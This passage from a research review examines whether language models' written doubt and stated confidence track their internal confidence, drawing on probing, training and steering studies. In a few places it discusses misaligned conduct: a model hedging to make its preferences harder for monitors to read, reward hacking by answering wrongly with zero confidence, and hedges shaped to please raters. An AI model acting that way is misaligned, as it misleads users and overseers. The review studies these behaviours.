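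In a more specific test, the researchers replaced the state at the line break in an answer with a high confidence rating with the state from an answer with a low one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings had much smaller effects, so the state carried some information about confidence, and the change was not just the result of damage caused by swapping.

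Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the flow of information between particular tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the flow from the question and answer to the final colon changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the flow from the line break to the colon changed about 21%. If the model calculated its confidence from scratch at the colon, the first block should have changed more ratings.

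These results are strong evidence against the model making up its rating at the very end, but they do not rule out other routes. Each block left most ratings unchanged. With the full instructions, which were over a hundred tokens long, blocking the flow of information from the line break to the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the instruction tokens passed the stored evaluation along. Those tokens could also have drawn on the answer directly and done some further evaluation after the request. The researchers therefore call storage and retrieval the dominant pathway in the cases they studied, but not the only one.

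The stored evaluation also differs from the signal that produces the answer. The hidden state just before the answer determines its first token, yet changing that state had no effect on the rating. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, while the state at the line break explained another 38%. However, the 38% figure is for layer 40, which is later than the layers where interventions at the line break had the most effect. In the quiz example, the "95" would then mostly reflect an evaluation of "Jupiter" after the model had written it, and only to a small extent the probability the model gave "Jupiter" when writing it.

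The main experiments suppressed any chain of thought. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights, swapping and restoring states still indicated that the line break mattered, but erasing the state there had little visible effect. Information about confidence was also present throughout the reasoning text, so the model could draw on it elsewhere. Podolak and Verma likewise found that a second model could reconstruct very similar ratings from R1's chain of thought alone. A reasoning model may therefore base its rating partly on how its own text sounds, in which case performed doubt in the chain could lower the rating too.

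### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

If the model evaluates its answer, it may be evaluating something other than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models then saw each answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to reply "I don't know". They were told about this choice only after giving their ratings.

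Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted the choice with how well it predicted a correct answer:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$$

The difference averaged +0.16 across all models, question sets and prompts, and was about as large in the four reasoning models as in the others. It was close to zero for token probabilities.

The difference could be positive even if the rating only estimated correctness. For example, if a model withheld every answer it rated below 70, the rating would predict its choices perfectly, but many answers above 70 would still be wrong. Kumaran therefore took the ratings of the four non-reasoning models and removed everything that token probability could account for. The remaining part of the rating still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance), so it seems to reflect how readily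 the model commits to an answer. The argument is weaker for the reasoning models, because the probability of a single answer token captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B show the same split. From the state directly after the answer, one probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The second score is about what Kumaran obtained by combining the model's two kinds of rating with its token probability, so the probe found little additional knowledge about correctness to support the claim that models know more than they report.

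### Knowing and reporting

The evidence that models fail to report their confidence accurately is clearest where two signals in the same model disagree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, points to probes that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. In the non-reasoning models Kumaran tested, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than either kind of confidence rating. In Zhang and colleagues' test, praising a model's earlier answer raised its ratings, even though the praise contained no information about the next question.

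But better reporting can't supply an estimate that the model doesn't have. With an AUROC of 0.66, a linear probe still can't distinguish many wrong answers from right ones. Probes also owe some of their advantage to training on graded answers. In the forecasting model, for example, the probe was better calibrated than the stated probability but ranked forecasts no better. Miao and Ungar's "readout failure" therefore describes part of the problem in small models well, but their claim that there is no knowledge deficit is too strong.

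Faithful calibration ignores correctness, so only the reporting failure matters for it. That failure also makes the stated number a poor measure of performed hesitancy. If a model writes "perhaps Jupiter", rates its confidence at 60 and gives Jupiter a token probability of 0.94, the agreement between the hedge and the rating doesn't show that the doubt is real. The "confidence direction" that Cheng and colleagues derived from stated ratings needs the same caution, because it may partly measure the model's tendency to keep its answer.

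## Why a settled model might write doubt, and when that is performance

If a model's text sounds 50% sure and its internal confidence is 0.94, the two are mismatched. Calling the doubt "performed" adds a claim about its cause, which is that something other than uncertainty produced the words. A thermometer that always reads five degrees low still responds to the temperature, and anyone who knows about the error can correct for it. A thermometer printed on cardboard shows 15 degrees in any weather. Fully performed hesitancy is like the printed thermometer, because the model would have written the doubt however sure it was:

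$$\Pr[\text{doubt} \mid \text{confidence set high}] \approx \Pr[\text{doubt} \mid \text{confidence set low}]$$

Here "set" means that a researcher changes the model's confidence without changing the question. The answer must also be settled, because doubt that can still change the answer serves a purpose.

Cheng and colleagues came close to this experiment when they steered models along a confidence direction. Lowering confidence made words such as "wait" more likely. If the direction really represents confidence, the doubt in those models was not wholly performed. Doubt can be partly performed. For example, if "wait" appears in 60% of chains when confidence is high and 90% when it is low, uncertainty explains only the extra 30 percentage points.

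### Four explanations

Suppose the model in the planet quiz has settled on Jupiter and then writes, "Wait, perhaps it is Saturn." It may do so out of habit, because its training text contains many solutions in which the writer pauses at such a point. It may be running a check that could have changed the answer but didn't, like the student who tries to divide 397. It may need the extra tokens, since each one gives it another pass through its layers, whatever the word is. Or the doubt may be a display that training reinforced because readers liked careful-sounding text. Different experiments would favor each explanation:

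| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Raise or lower the model's confidence | The amount of doubt stays the same |
| Check | Plant an error just before the doubt | The model finds the error and changes its answer |
| Extra computation | Replace the doubt with neutral text of equal length, or delete it | Accuracy holds after replacement but falls after deletion |
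| Display | Change the reader or the stakes, but not the question | The doubt changes while internal confidence doesn't |

GPT-OSS 20B kept its AIME answers when Scalena and colleagues removed the text after the commitment boundary, so extra computation looks like a weak explanation for doubt that comes after the answer has settled.

The other explanations can be true at the same time. For example, a pilot who reads a checklist before every flight out of habit, without doubting the fuel gauge, still occasionally finds that the tank is low.

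### Grice's rules and the reward for correct answers

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation depends on cooperation. He grouped what listeners expect of a speaker under four headings: Quality (saying only what one has evidence for), Relation (being relevant), Quantity (giving as much information as the listener needs and no more), and Manner (being clear).

Boppana and colleagues use Grice's maxims to explain why a chain of thought can be sensible and still hide an early conclusion. A chain that goes off topic or relies on false statements is more likely to end in a wrong answer, so rewarding correct final answers encourages Relation and Quality. It doesn't encourage Quantity or Manner, because the model gains no reward by stopping early or disclosing that it already has the answer. A monitor that reads the chain as if a cooperative speaker had written it will therefore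 wait too long for the conclusion.

The account also covers some hedges. If someone who knows that the keys are in the car says they *might* be in the car, the statement isn't false, but the listener will infer that the speaker doesn't know, because a cooperative speaker would have said more. A confident model that writes "Perhaps it is Jupiter" breaks the rule of Quantity in the same way. If it writes "I'm not sure", it breaks the rule of Quality, because the statement is untrue. The reward would discourage such statements only if they led to wrong answers, and a false remark about confidence may not make the answer any worse.

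Still, the account better explains why a model doesn't disclose its early conclusion than why it expresses doubt. A model that reaches a conclusion early could keep calculating calmly, and Grice's rules don't predict that it will write "wait" instead. Boppana and colleagues also acknowledge that real training rewards more than the final answer, and that their framing explains less about reasoning that justifies a conclusion after the fact.

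### Doubt that does useful work

Kim, Luo and colleagues make the best case for written doubt in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They argue that in most failed reasoning by ordinary models, each step looks consistent with the one before, so no contradiction appears to prompt a correction. A model that sometimes questions its work without a visible reason can escape such a chain. They call putting uncertainty into words "epistemic verbalization".

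Researchers used GPT-5 to search mathematics solutions for chains of reasoning that went wrong, recovered and reached the correct answer. In ordinary models, under 1% of outputs contained a self-correction, nearly always after an explicit error. Reasoning models corrected themselves far more often, and in 22% to 35% of those cases the model had expressed doubt about a step before any error was visible.

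Most of these unprompted doubts were unnecessary, as only 24.4% of them, averaged over four reasoning models, occurred in a chain that was wrong. Whether that is a poor result depends on how many chains were wrong overall. The doubts would be more than twice as accurate as randomly placed ones if one chain in ten was wrong, but no better than random if one in four was. A doubt about a correct chain also isn't necessarily performed, because the model may have been unsure of a correct step.

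Kim and colleagues then inserted doubt themselves. They took wrong solutions from two base models, cut them at four points between 20% and 90% of their length, and let the models continue, either directly or after a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" Adding the phrase led to the right answer in about 15% of the failed attempts. When the cut came late in the solution, continuing without the phrase almost never did. "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" also helped, although it contains no instruction to check anything.

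In this experiment, the doubt helped even though the researchers wrote it, so doubt can be useful without reporting the model's uncertainty. A "wait" that a model writes out of habit could help in the same way. But the test used only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how many right answers the same phrase would make wrong. It also didn't compare the phrase with a neutral one of similar length.

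When Kim and colleagues blocked nine words, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", the accuracy of two distilled R1 models fell by around 10%, even though the models sometimes found other ways to express doubt. They also trained models on 800 of the models' own solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. After this training, a distilled R1 with 32 billion weights solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, down from 24. However, the training set contained only problems that the model had solved correctly without voicing doubt, and these were probably easier than average. Some of the loss may come from the model learning to treat every problem like an easy one.

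Other researchers found that blocking the same kind of words shortened the reasoning and kept performance at a level they considered acceptable (*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, 2025). They took their list of words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on an AIME exam. The models and word lists differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other.

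The effect of removing a "wait" may depend on which one is removed. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines reflections that merely confirm what the model has already written. These tended to begin with a "wait" that the model had given a low probability. Blocking the word only when its probability was below about 0.3 shortened the output without hurting performance. At a probability of 0.2, the model would have continued some other way four times out of five, so random sampling is enough to explain part of this hesitation.

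### How training spreads and removes hedges

Distillation can pass on the habit with very few examples. Kim and colleagues trained several models on LIMO, a set of 800 solutions by reasoning models in which "wait" appears an average of 77 times per solution. Eight hundred solutions are too few to teach much mathematics, yet three models became up to 2.6 times as accurate on the 2024 AIME. Others became substantially less accurate, apparently because they had assigned words like "wait" very low probability before this training and did not learn to use them well.

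A distilled model therefore learns to write doubts that another model expressed about its own work. It may learn when a doubt is useful, or only where such words usually appear. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's output for a list of reflection words, and "wait" made up 97.2% of the matches. This is some evidence of habit, since reporting degrees of doubt would take more than one word. But distillation doesn't always widen the gap between a model's text and its computation, and Li and colleagues found no simple link between a model's training and how well the two agreed.

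Training on human preferences pushes final answers in the other direction, toward plain statements with no comment on confidence. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and reinforce the answers that score well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined such data for "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", and "weakeners", such as "I think". People penalized weakeners and didn't favor strengtheners, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with strengtheners.

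Newer systems still penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes the penalty as common among reward models and presents a correction that made the tested models more likely to prefer a hedged wrong answer to a firm wrong one. AI judges, which often replace human raters, can penalize hedging even more. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's share of wins fell from 58.6% to 22.8% when the researchers added uncertain wording to its answers.

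If raters judge only the final answer, this pressure would remove hedges from the answer but not from the chain of thought. That would explain why answers in 2024 and 2025 mostly sounded too sure, while reasoning text often sounds too hesitant. None of these studies tested this explanation by having raters judge the chain of thought as well.

Developers can also train a model to express uncertainty about a particular question. When users ask Claude whether it is conscious, it often replies that it is "genuinely uncertain". The forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* offers two possible explanations. Training may have rewarded the uncertain reply directly, or it may have given the model the reasons for uncertainty, from which the model reached the same view. The post quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which calls some of this hedging "overly performative".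 Anthropic had used influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect an output, and often traced the hedging to material about Claude's character and uncertain consciousness. This is good evidence that training encouraged the hedge, but not that the model has a settled answer, because nobody has measured its confidence on that question.

### What developers ask for

Developers' published rules treat needless hedging as a fault, but a smaller one than false certainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. One example asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", a string that appears in many programming tutorials. Giving the right hash plainly is fine, while putting "If I remember correctly" in front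 of it is a minor issue.

A ranking doesn't settle when to hedge, because that depends on how much better one outcome is than the next. Say that a hedge costs the user $c$ when the answer is right and saves the user $g$ when it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability $p$, hedging pays when

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

For a film's release date, $g$ and $c$ might be equal, and the model should hedge only below 50% confidence. For a drug dose, $g$ might be 19 times $c$, and the model should hedge below 95%. If it is 90% confident of both, it should state the date plainly and hedge the dose. Under the 2025 rules, the model should likewise express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and be more explicit when the stakes are high.

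OpenAI's rule conflicts with faithful calibration, which requires the same wording whenever internal confidence is the same. If a researcher ignores the stakes, the hedges of a model that follows the rule will seem not to match its confidence. They would still depend on confidence, but the threshold for hedging would differ for each kind of question.

OpenAI has updated the document several times since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. The latest version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The company dropped most of its detailed style rules, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026)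 adds that style should now depend more on what users prefer. That could be a problem for hedges, which convey information as well as being a matter of style. User preferences already affect them. In March, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company reduced both "unnecessary" caveats and overly declarative phrasing in GPT-5.3 Instant after user feedback. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

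Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, sets "high standards of honesty". The requirements summarized in *Claude's Constitution* include calibration and freedom from "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. Needless hedging violates the calibration requirement as much as false certainty does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a growing contrast between OpenAI's Model Spec, which is built on rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution, which is built on character.

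### Two hard cases

A model writes a correct proof, adds "Wait, let me verify step 3", reworks the step, finds no error and repeats its conclusion. It may already have assigned a 98% probability to the proof being correct. But if its checks catch half of all errors, checking will catch an error in one such proof in a hundred, so high confidence alone doesn't make the check a performance. Planting an error in step 3 would test whether the check is real. If the model catches the error, the check was real even in the runs where it found nothing. If the model copies the faulty step and labels it correct, the text only looks like a check. A minority of the re-checks that Long and colleagues examined uncovered an error, which suggests that both kinds exist.

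A model that writes "I'm not sure step 3 is right" is making a claim about its confidence, and that claim can be false even when the check that follows is genuine. A chain of thought can therefore contain performed doubt in one sentence and a real check in the next. "Let me verify step 3" would introduce the same check without making any claim about confidence.

In the second case, a user states that Saturn has the shortest day, and the model replies, "I think it may actually be Jupiter," though its internal confidence in Jupiter is 0.99. A one-sentence reply leaves no room for a check, and the model hardly needs the extra words to compute an answer it already has, so the remaining explanations are habit and display. Habit is likelier if the model also writes "I think" when the user is right. If it hedges only when it contradicts someone, the hedge is a display shaped by its effect on the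 reader.

People often hedge when they have no doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", and notes that speakers hedge more towards people of higher status, and also to protect their own credibility. Readers may assume that a model has similar motives, when its hedges may just reflect its training. Colleagues aren't misled by each other's polite hedges because they both know the convention, but a reader often can't tell whether a model is being polite or is unsure.

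This confusion can lead people to reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI partner's contributions turn by turn. When an automatic system wrongly hedged correct turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 87% to 49%. The study was small, and the automatic hedges had no statistically significant effect on correct turns overall. Still, if readers take the model's "I think" about Jupiter as doubt, some of them will keep believing the answer is Saturn.

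### Whether performance needs intent

On one view, a model performs doubt only if it represents what a reader will conclude and writes the doubt to produce that conclusion. A "wait" learned from 800 examples would then be a mannerism, and most of the cases above would not count as performance. Doubt that training reinforced might not count either. Hoverflies have yellow and black stripes because birds avoid wasps, but hoverflies aren't trying to fool birds. A hedge may likewise exist because of its effect on raters, without the model aiming for that effect.

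The opposing view is that whether text is performance depends on how it relates to the model's computation. A reader of "perhaps it is Saturn" draws the same wrong conclusion whether or not the model intended it. Researchers can also estimate when an answer settles and how confident the model is, but they have no comparable measure of intent. Boppana and colleagues use "performative" in this sense, and say that any communicative intent a reasoning model has is at most a means to its reward.

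The second view is better for deciding whether a given hedge is informative, but intent matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. A mannerism should persist when nobody is reading, whereas a strategic display should depend on the audience. The forum post about Claude repeats a suggestion by Claude Opus 4.6 that a model could express uncertainty to make its real preferences harder for monitors to read, but offers no evidence for it. One could test for such a strategy by telling a model in some runs that its chain of thought is private and in others that a monitor will read it, then comparing how much doubt it writes when its internal confidence is the same. A difference would show that the audience matters, but it wouldn't establish strategy, because the model might have learned from ordinary text that people write more carefully when someone is watching.

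## Training and steering models to state the confidence they have

Suppose a model answers "Jupiter" in 19 of 20 samples but still writes "perhaps it is Jupiter". Developers who want better wording must first decide whether it should reflect how consistently the model gives an answer or how often such answers are correct. If answers this consistent are right only 70% of the time, the model should write "almost certainly" to reflect its consistency, but "probably" to reflect its accuracy.

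Three questions help to judge any such correction. The first is whether the model's wording now follows its internal confidence from one question to the next, since it might only have become more cautious about everything. The second is whether the effect carries over from short answers to free conversation and reasoning text. The third is whether internal confidence itself changed, because training changes the weights that produce both the answer and the hedge. A model that said "perhaps Jupiter" when it was sure of the answer could keep the "perhaps" and become less sure, which would also make its wording match its confidence.

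### Hedges that match the model's own answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which needs no answer key. They draw ten answers from the model for each training question and measure its confidence in an answer as the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. A fixed table converts this share into a hedge, from "certain" (above 0.90) through "likely" (0.55 to 0.70) and "unlikely" (0.20 to 0.30) down to "impossible". A second model rewrites the answer to include the hedge, and the researchers then train the original model further on the hedged answers.

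If seven of the ten answers are "Jupiter" and three are "Saturn", each "Jupiter" agrees with six of the other nine (0.67) and becomes "It is likely that Jupiter has the shortest day". Each "Saturn" agrees with two of the other nine (0.22) and becomes "It is unlikely that Saturn has the shortest day". All ten stay in the training set, so 70% of them still name Jupiter. The model should therefore learn the hedges without coming to prefer a different answer.

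To test this on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question before training and 20 after, grouped them by meaning, and computed the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - p'_c|$$

where $p_c$ and $p'_c$ are the shares of answers with meaning $c$ before and after. If Jupiter's share fell from 70% to 60% and Saturn's rose from 30% to 40%, the distance would be 0.10. The measured distances were close to those between two batches of answers from the untrained model, so internal confidence hardly moved. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions.

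The faithfulness scores (cMFG) on PopQA rose in all three models:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for hedges | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

A model that hedges indiscriminately can score up to 0.75, so these scores need a further check. The larger OLMo model used all nine levels of hedge and scored 0.78. If it had assigned the same mix of hedges at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, so its actual score is good evidence that its wording follows its internal confidence from question to question. It scored almost as well on two other sets of factual questions (0.76 and 0.77), but the researchers tested only short answers.

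Training also added some needless hedges. In 94 of 932 answers, the wording became less faithful to the model's confidence, and the drop was largest on questions where the model was very confident. The untrained model stated nearly everything firmly, which was faithful whenever it was sure, so any hedge on those answers made them less faithful. "Very likely" appeared in 27% of the 94 answers, compared with 7.5% of all answers.

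Faithful wording can also be awkward. The model described more than half of its answers as impossible or almost impossible. If a model writes that a certain person is "unlikely" to have directed a film, the hedge may match its confidence exactly, but a user will wonder why it named that person.

A later method separates the confidence estimate from the wording. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to give every sentence a confidence score, and reward scores that agree with repeated sampling. The model also predicts what share of its scores will be faithful. Among the answers with above-average faithfulness, those with more accurate predictions get more weight in training, according to

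$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{measured}})^2$$

If 80% of the scores are faithful and the model predicted 50%, $Z$ is 0.91. A second language model then rewrites the answer with hedges that match the scores.

Liu and colleagues report that this extra weighting improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, and that the gains extended to ten tasks after training on a single dataset. Because another model writes the hedges, the result shows that the first model can learn to report its consistency as a number, but not that it would choose well between "perhaps" and "probably" by itself. The reward mainly targeted consistency, but it also included correctness and ordinary calibration.

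### A pre-registered failure and its rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions before training. The author pre-registered the study, filing the plan, including the conditions for stopping, before collecting the evaluation data.

The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. It was then trained to state a confidence based on how many of those answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the study's title, this target depends on correctness rather than consistency. If the model wrongly answered "Saturn" all ten times, it would be perfectly consistent, but its target confidence would be 5%.

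The plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training on mistakes. That left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%. A model can fit such data by stating 95% every time, and this one nearly did. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment met its condition for stopping.

The author then restored the 893 excluded questions and trained again. This time the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers but with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain.

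However, almost every stated number was now either 5% or 95%. The answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The training data made this likely, because the model's ten answers to each question were all correct or all wrong for 85% of the questions. The model learned to sort questions into two groups, which is too coarse for choosing between "probably" and "possibly".

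Accuracy on trivia still fell by 7.5 points in the rescued version, so the training changed the answers as well as the reports about them. Transfer was limited, with AUROC on MMLU rising from 0.535 before training to 0.616 after. MMLU accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, which may explain much of the rise. The author chose the rescue after seeing the failure, so the result needs replication.

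### Why a Brier reward favors honest numbers

Training for correctness requires a reward that the model can't increase by misstating its confidence. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, is the squared distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average loss is

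$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Changing $q$ affects only the second term on the right, which is zero only when $q = p$. If the model's belief is 0.9, stating 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.18, twice the 0.09 it would get by stating 0.9. Rounding up to 1.0 raises the expected loss only slightly, to 0.10, so a small exaggeration is barely penalized.

This reward has a loophole if it stands alone. A model that deliberately answers "Earth" and states a confidence of 0 loses nothing, which beats an honest 0.9 on Jupiter. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

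$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - (q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}])^2$$

If the model states its true probability $p$ of being correct, its average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. That is 0.81 for Jupiter and 0 for the deliberate mistake, so the model earns the most by giving its most likely answer with the true probability. Damani and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

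*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a logarithmic reward, $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. Like the Brier score, this reward is highest on average when the model states its actual belief, but it penalizes false certainty more. If the model's belief is 0.9, stating 0.99 instead raises the average loss from 0.33 to 0.47 under the logarithmic reward and from 0.090 to 0.098 under the Brier score.

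Adding a point for correctness would not remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose here. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than a deliberate mistake would score. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the answer fixed and scoring only the confidence.

Neither reward trains the model to state its internal confidence, as measured by repeated sampling. The model that is perfectly consistent about novelists' birthplaces but right only 60% of the time would get the highest reward by stating a confidence of 0.6, which is needless doubt by the standard of faithful calibration. Correctness training can therefore produce more of what looks like performed hesitancy, even when it works as intended.

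### Results of calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also trained it on mathematics in a separate run. The "before" figures for RLCR in the table come from the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers. For *Rewarding Doubt*, they come from Llama 3 8B before the training.

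| Training | Test questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| RLCR on mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| RLCR on mathematics | Five other sets | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 |
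| *Rewarding Doubt* on TriviaQA | MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* on TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 |

The ordinary model answered 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its figures are what a model with that accuracy would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. RLCR made the model's stated confidence informative and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The benefit carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the error there was still large, at 0.21, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

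A lower calibration error doesn't always mean that a model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports results for an RLCR model on competition mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, its calibration error was 0.134, compared with 0.665 for the original model, but its AUROC was almost the same (0.621 against 0.612). The model seems to have learned mainly that such problems are hard. On the 2024 AIME, the AUROC did improve, from 0.674 to 0.823. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these AUROCs are not very precise. On CommonsenseQA, the model's ranking improved but its calibration did not.

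These measures all compare stated confidence with correctness, so they don't show whether the stated numbers follow internal confidence. Damani and colleagues' data include one suggestive comparison. In the ordinary model, the probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong HotpotQA answers with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the numbers stated by the RLCR-trained model. Yet those probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36. The researchers attribute this overconfidence to the chain of thought, in which the model usually commits to an answer before it writes the answer field. RLCR's reward also covers the answer, so training probably changed internal confidence along with the stated number. *Rewarding Doubt* left accuracy unchanged at 63.1%, but how strongly a model favors each answer can change even when its accuracy doesn't.

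Later methods obtain the confidence score differently. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trains confidence separately from reasoning so that the two goals don't compete. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained to write their confidence as a number tend to use only a handful of values. Its method calculates confidence from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens and trains that value directly. This gives a finer scale, but the wording of the answer could stay the same.

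### Steering the number or the wording

Miao and Ungar correct stated confidence while the model runs, using the nearly separate directions they had found for expected accuracy and stated confidence. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicts how likely the model is to solve the problem. They then steer the model just strongly enough to make it state that probability.

The direction for stated confidence comes from comparing a model's hidden states on the same question under 11 different notes that encouraged more or less confidence. Because each comparison stays within one question, the question's difficulty largely cancels out. The steering strength is chosen using the average number the model states at each strength. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, that average was 66 without steering, 49 at a strength of −0.25 and 36 at −0.50. If the probe predicts a 40% chance of success,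 the right strength is therefore about −0.4.

Miao and Ungar describe the result as a four- to sevenfold improvement in calibration, though their own figures cover a wider range:

| Model | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The model's stated confidence now follows the probe on each question, but only when averaged over 50 ratings, and a user would see just one. The model also rates a problem without solving it and solves it in a separate run, so the steering doesn't affect its answers or the confidence behind them. When the researchers steered the model while it rated and solved a problem together, its accuracy fell, which is a serious obstacle to using the method in conversation.

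The confidence direction from mathematics also shifted ratings on trivia and general knowledge, but Miao and Ungar report the full correction only for mathematics. A program with access to the probe could skip the steering and show the probe's number directly to the user.

Ji and colleagues steer the wording instead, toward the model's own consistency. Their steering strength is the gap between semantic uncertainty (how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and verbal uncertainty (how unsure the text sounds):

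$$\alpha = \text{clip}(\text{semantic} - \text{verbal},\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max})$$

The method clips every negative gap to zero, so it can add missing doubt but can't remove needless doubt. For example, if a model writes "perhaps Jupiter" with a verbal uncertainty of 0.50 and a semantic uncertainty of 0.05, the strength is 0 and the hedge stays.

Within that limit, it brought the two kinds of uncertainty closer together, raising their average correlation from 0.28 to 0.60 in Mistral 7B and from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral's refusal rate also rose from 7.8% to 21.2% of questions, so part of the improvement came from saying "I don't know" rather than from finer hedging.

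Steering in a random direction also reduced confident wrong answers. On TriviaQA, it lowered their rate in Llama from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as far as the uncertainty direction did (19.0%). The gap between the two directions was larger on the other two sets of questions. Subtracting the uncertainty direction makes answers sound surer, so allowing negative steering strengths might remove needless hedges, but Ji and colleagues did not test this.

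### Confidence in reasoning text

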